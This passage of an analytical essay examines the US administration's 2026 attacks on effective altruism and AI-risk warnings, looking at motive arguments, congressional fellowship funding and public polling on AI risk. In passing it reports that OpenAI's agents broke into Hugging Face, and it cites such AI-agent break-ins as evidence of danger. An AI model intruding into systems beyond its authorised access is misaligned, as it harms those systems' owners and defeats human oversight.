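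The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military (quoted in Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). His complaint is about who controls the armed forces' technology, not about extinction.

A week later, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump was circulating in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, and also mentioned abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, note that the adviser didn't directly connect those subjects to Amodei.

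### Motive, truth and policy

The campaign conflated three claims. The first was that the people warning about AI want money, power or an election victory, or care too little about Americans. The second was that the danger is a hoax, and the third was that the United States shouldn't slow down. Nearly all the evidence was about those people's motives.

Even that evidence is mixed. Coxon gave up his shares by leaving Anthropic, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, and Anthropic was then preparing for a record stock market sale. His motive probably wasn't money. Hubinger replied to him publicly that Anthropic wasn't clearly on track to align a superintelligence, which was poor advertising for the company. Trump asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies, implying that their motives were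 suspect. One obvious answer is that they believe what they say. Raji's answer, that licences keep out competitors, is also possible, but it explains support for licences better than support for a general slowdown, which would hurt the leading companies most.

Suppose, though, that the worst about motive were true. A reader who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster hears a warning from a researcher with nothing to gain, who would be three times as likely to give it if the danger were real. The reader's estimate should rise to

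(3 × 5) ÷ (3 × 5 + 95) = 13.6%

Now the reader learns that a funder pays the researcher to give this warning whether or not it is true. The warning then carries no information, so the estimate goes back to 5 per cent, not to zero. Exposing a motive can be a reason to disregard someone's testimony, but Trump would need evidence about AI to show that the danger is a hoax.

Motive also matters less where outsiders can check the facts. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal judgement, so his interests and friendships affect how far anyone should trust it. But who funds AI safety doesn't change the fact that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nor does sincerity show that a claim is true. Coxon's sacrifice shows that he believes what he says, but William Miller's followers were also sincere, and their prediction was wrong.

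The memo's list of misplaced loyalties has some basis. Effective altruists send most of their health money abroad, some worry about shrimp, and strong longtermists give future people enormous weight. But most effective altruists want foreigners to count equally with citizens, not ahead of them, and fewer than half of the movement's members endorsed a view close to strong longtermism in the 2024 survey. More importantly, none of this affects the danger to Americans. If AI had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected American death toll would be about 340,000. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending on catastrophic risks counted only American lives, so even someone who cared about nobody else could accept it.

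Trump's side also has arguments about AI itself. Doescher (2026), in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, criticises calls to slow down and holds that the greater danger is AI that is too weak. According to Scribner, the administration argues that the movement's approach to AI safety could let China take the lead. This argument would be just as good if every effective altruist were honest and sensible, so attacking the movement adds nothing to it. Researchers at the AI companies reason similarly when they keep working because a less careful rival might otherwise win. An international agreement that also bound China would meet the objection if governments could enforce it, but Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. His officials could reasonably doubt that China would comply, but that dispute is about inspections and chips and has little to do with effective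 altruists' concern for shrimp welfare.

### Who pays for advice

It is still fair to ask who funds policy advice, and Bordelon's reporting gave good reasons to ask. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows shouldn't work on subjects where their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who once chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, wanted full disclosure. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that only appeared independent.

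Horizon's director replied that the programme had no policy goals and did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, which weakens that reply. It also wrote that candidates did not need to hold any particular worldview, so the document shows a preference more than a test of belief.

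Bordelon's most troubling example involved RAND. In 2023, Jeff Alstott, a researcher there, told a group of other funders that he had shared a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the funders to keep the plan and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan wasn't final. Even so, 40 staff is a lot of people to show a draft that voters couldn't see, and critics who didn't know about the plan couldn't respond to it.

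Stretton's standard would exclude much other advice. Federal law has let nonprofits pay for such fellows since 1970, and scientific societies also fund them. Both supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy told Bordelon that its network had grown largely because Congress had so few staff who understood technology. If Congress paid for its own experts, it would depend less on every outside funder, including companies that want no rules. The standard should also apply to the administration's friends. Nvidia would sell fewer chips to AI companies in a slowdown, so there is as much reason to question Huang's optimism as there is to question the warnings of Moskovitz, who has invested in Anthropic.

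The word "took over" in Bordelon's headline has not aged well. Three years later the movement's opponents were running the executive branch.

### Singer's reply and the critics on the left

Peter Singer answered the Pentagon in October. He defended the movement's record on AI and wrote that the administration attacking it had cut foreign aid. Research suggests those cuts have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. Singer said that he is no "AI doomer", that AI can go well, and that he rejects criticism made in bad faith.

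Singer's point about aid is a serious charge against the administration, but like the attack he is answering, it doesn't address whether AI is dangerous. Officials who cut aid could still be right that AI will stay under control. Singer's comparison of the movement's popularity with Trump's is also irrelevant to the danger. His point about the break-ins by AI agents is stronger, because the break-ins are evidence about AI.

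Anthropic mostly responded by distancing itself from effective altruism. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who helps write the principles for its Claude models, has said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". Amodei has said he isn't a member of the movement. Both statements may be true, but they don't challenge the administration's premise, since they imply that a link with the movement would be damaging.

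Nolan and Forlini think that Trump and other opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit a much wider fear before it leads to legislation. This too is a claim about motive, and it could be right even if the fear is unjustified.

Critics on the left describe the movement in similar terms but blame it for nearly the opposite. The memo portrays effective altruists as a fringe group who obstruct American technology, whereas Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the wealth and power they wanted for themselves. Gyauch-Lewis is also critical of the White House, describing it as hostile to both effectiveness and altruism. Jacobin instead criticizes the movement for increasingly funding other effective altruists.

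Each account explains some of the facts. The movement gave Sam Bankman-Fried a noble reason to get rich, and several of its largest donors made their money in technology. But if the movement simply justified oligarchy, more oligarchs would probably like it. Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, are promoting AI's benefits while others call for restraint, and some of the movement's harshest critics are technology investors. One Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit".

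A person could accept everything Gyauch-Lewis says about billionaires and conclude that governments should regulate AI companies much more strictly. Raji and her colleagues had already taken that view in 2023. Critics can therefore use the same description of a rich, well-connected network to argue for more regulation or less, depending on what they already want from the government.

### What Americans think

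Many Americans fear AI, which is evidence against the charge that this fear is the project of one small movement. In a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63 per cent of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Two weeks after Trump's posts, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival.

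These answers show that worry is widespread, but not how likely people think the disaster is. "Moderate" and "concerned" don't specify a probability, and people have given very different odds of extinction when researchers changed the format of the question. Quinnipiac's respondents were also much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

The Politico figure is poor evidence for Nolan and Forlini's suggestion that worry has grown since the administration's campaign began. On 16 September, two days after Trump's posts, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll with much the same result. If it was the same poll, most or all of the interviews probably took place before the campaign.

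Worry about AI does increasingly divide along political lines. In 2023, 45 per cent of conservatives and 42 per cent of liberals worried about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* now puts the figures at 44 per cent for conservatives and 61 per cent for liberals. In late September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The campaign may widen this gap, but it can't have caused all of a change that took place over three years. Many conservatives still worry about AI ending humanity, although the president calls that worry a hoax.

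Few of these people can have got the worry from being members of the movement. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* examined a YouGov poll in which 22 per cent of Americans said they were familiar with effective altruism. After strict checks in a larger survey, it estimated that only 2.6 per cent had really heard of the movement. That estimate is older than the Pentagon's post, which must have made the movement better known. Sacks could still reply that people absorbed the movement's ideas without learning its name, and the groups it funds have certainly helped to spread those ideas. The worry's popularity doesn't make it correct, but officials who want to dismiss it now have to answer most of the public, including many of their own voters.

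On policy, the public is closer to those calling for restraint than to Trump. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Opinion of the movement itself is harder to measure. Singer claims that effective altruism has majority support among people familiar with its tenets, citing The Economist's October report, *How effective altruism conquered the world*, but he gives no percentages. If the pollsters took people's word that they were familiar with it, many were probably reacting to a pleasant-sounding name. If the pollsters explained the tenets first, people were approving of doing good with evidence, which few oppose, and their answers would be little evidence of what they think about AI. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) describes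 a tracking survey in which Rethink Priorities asked roughly 5,600 American adults about the movement in early 2025. Repeating the questions would show whether the administration's attacks have made effective altruism less popular or only better known.
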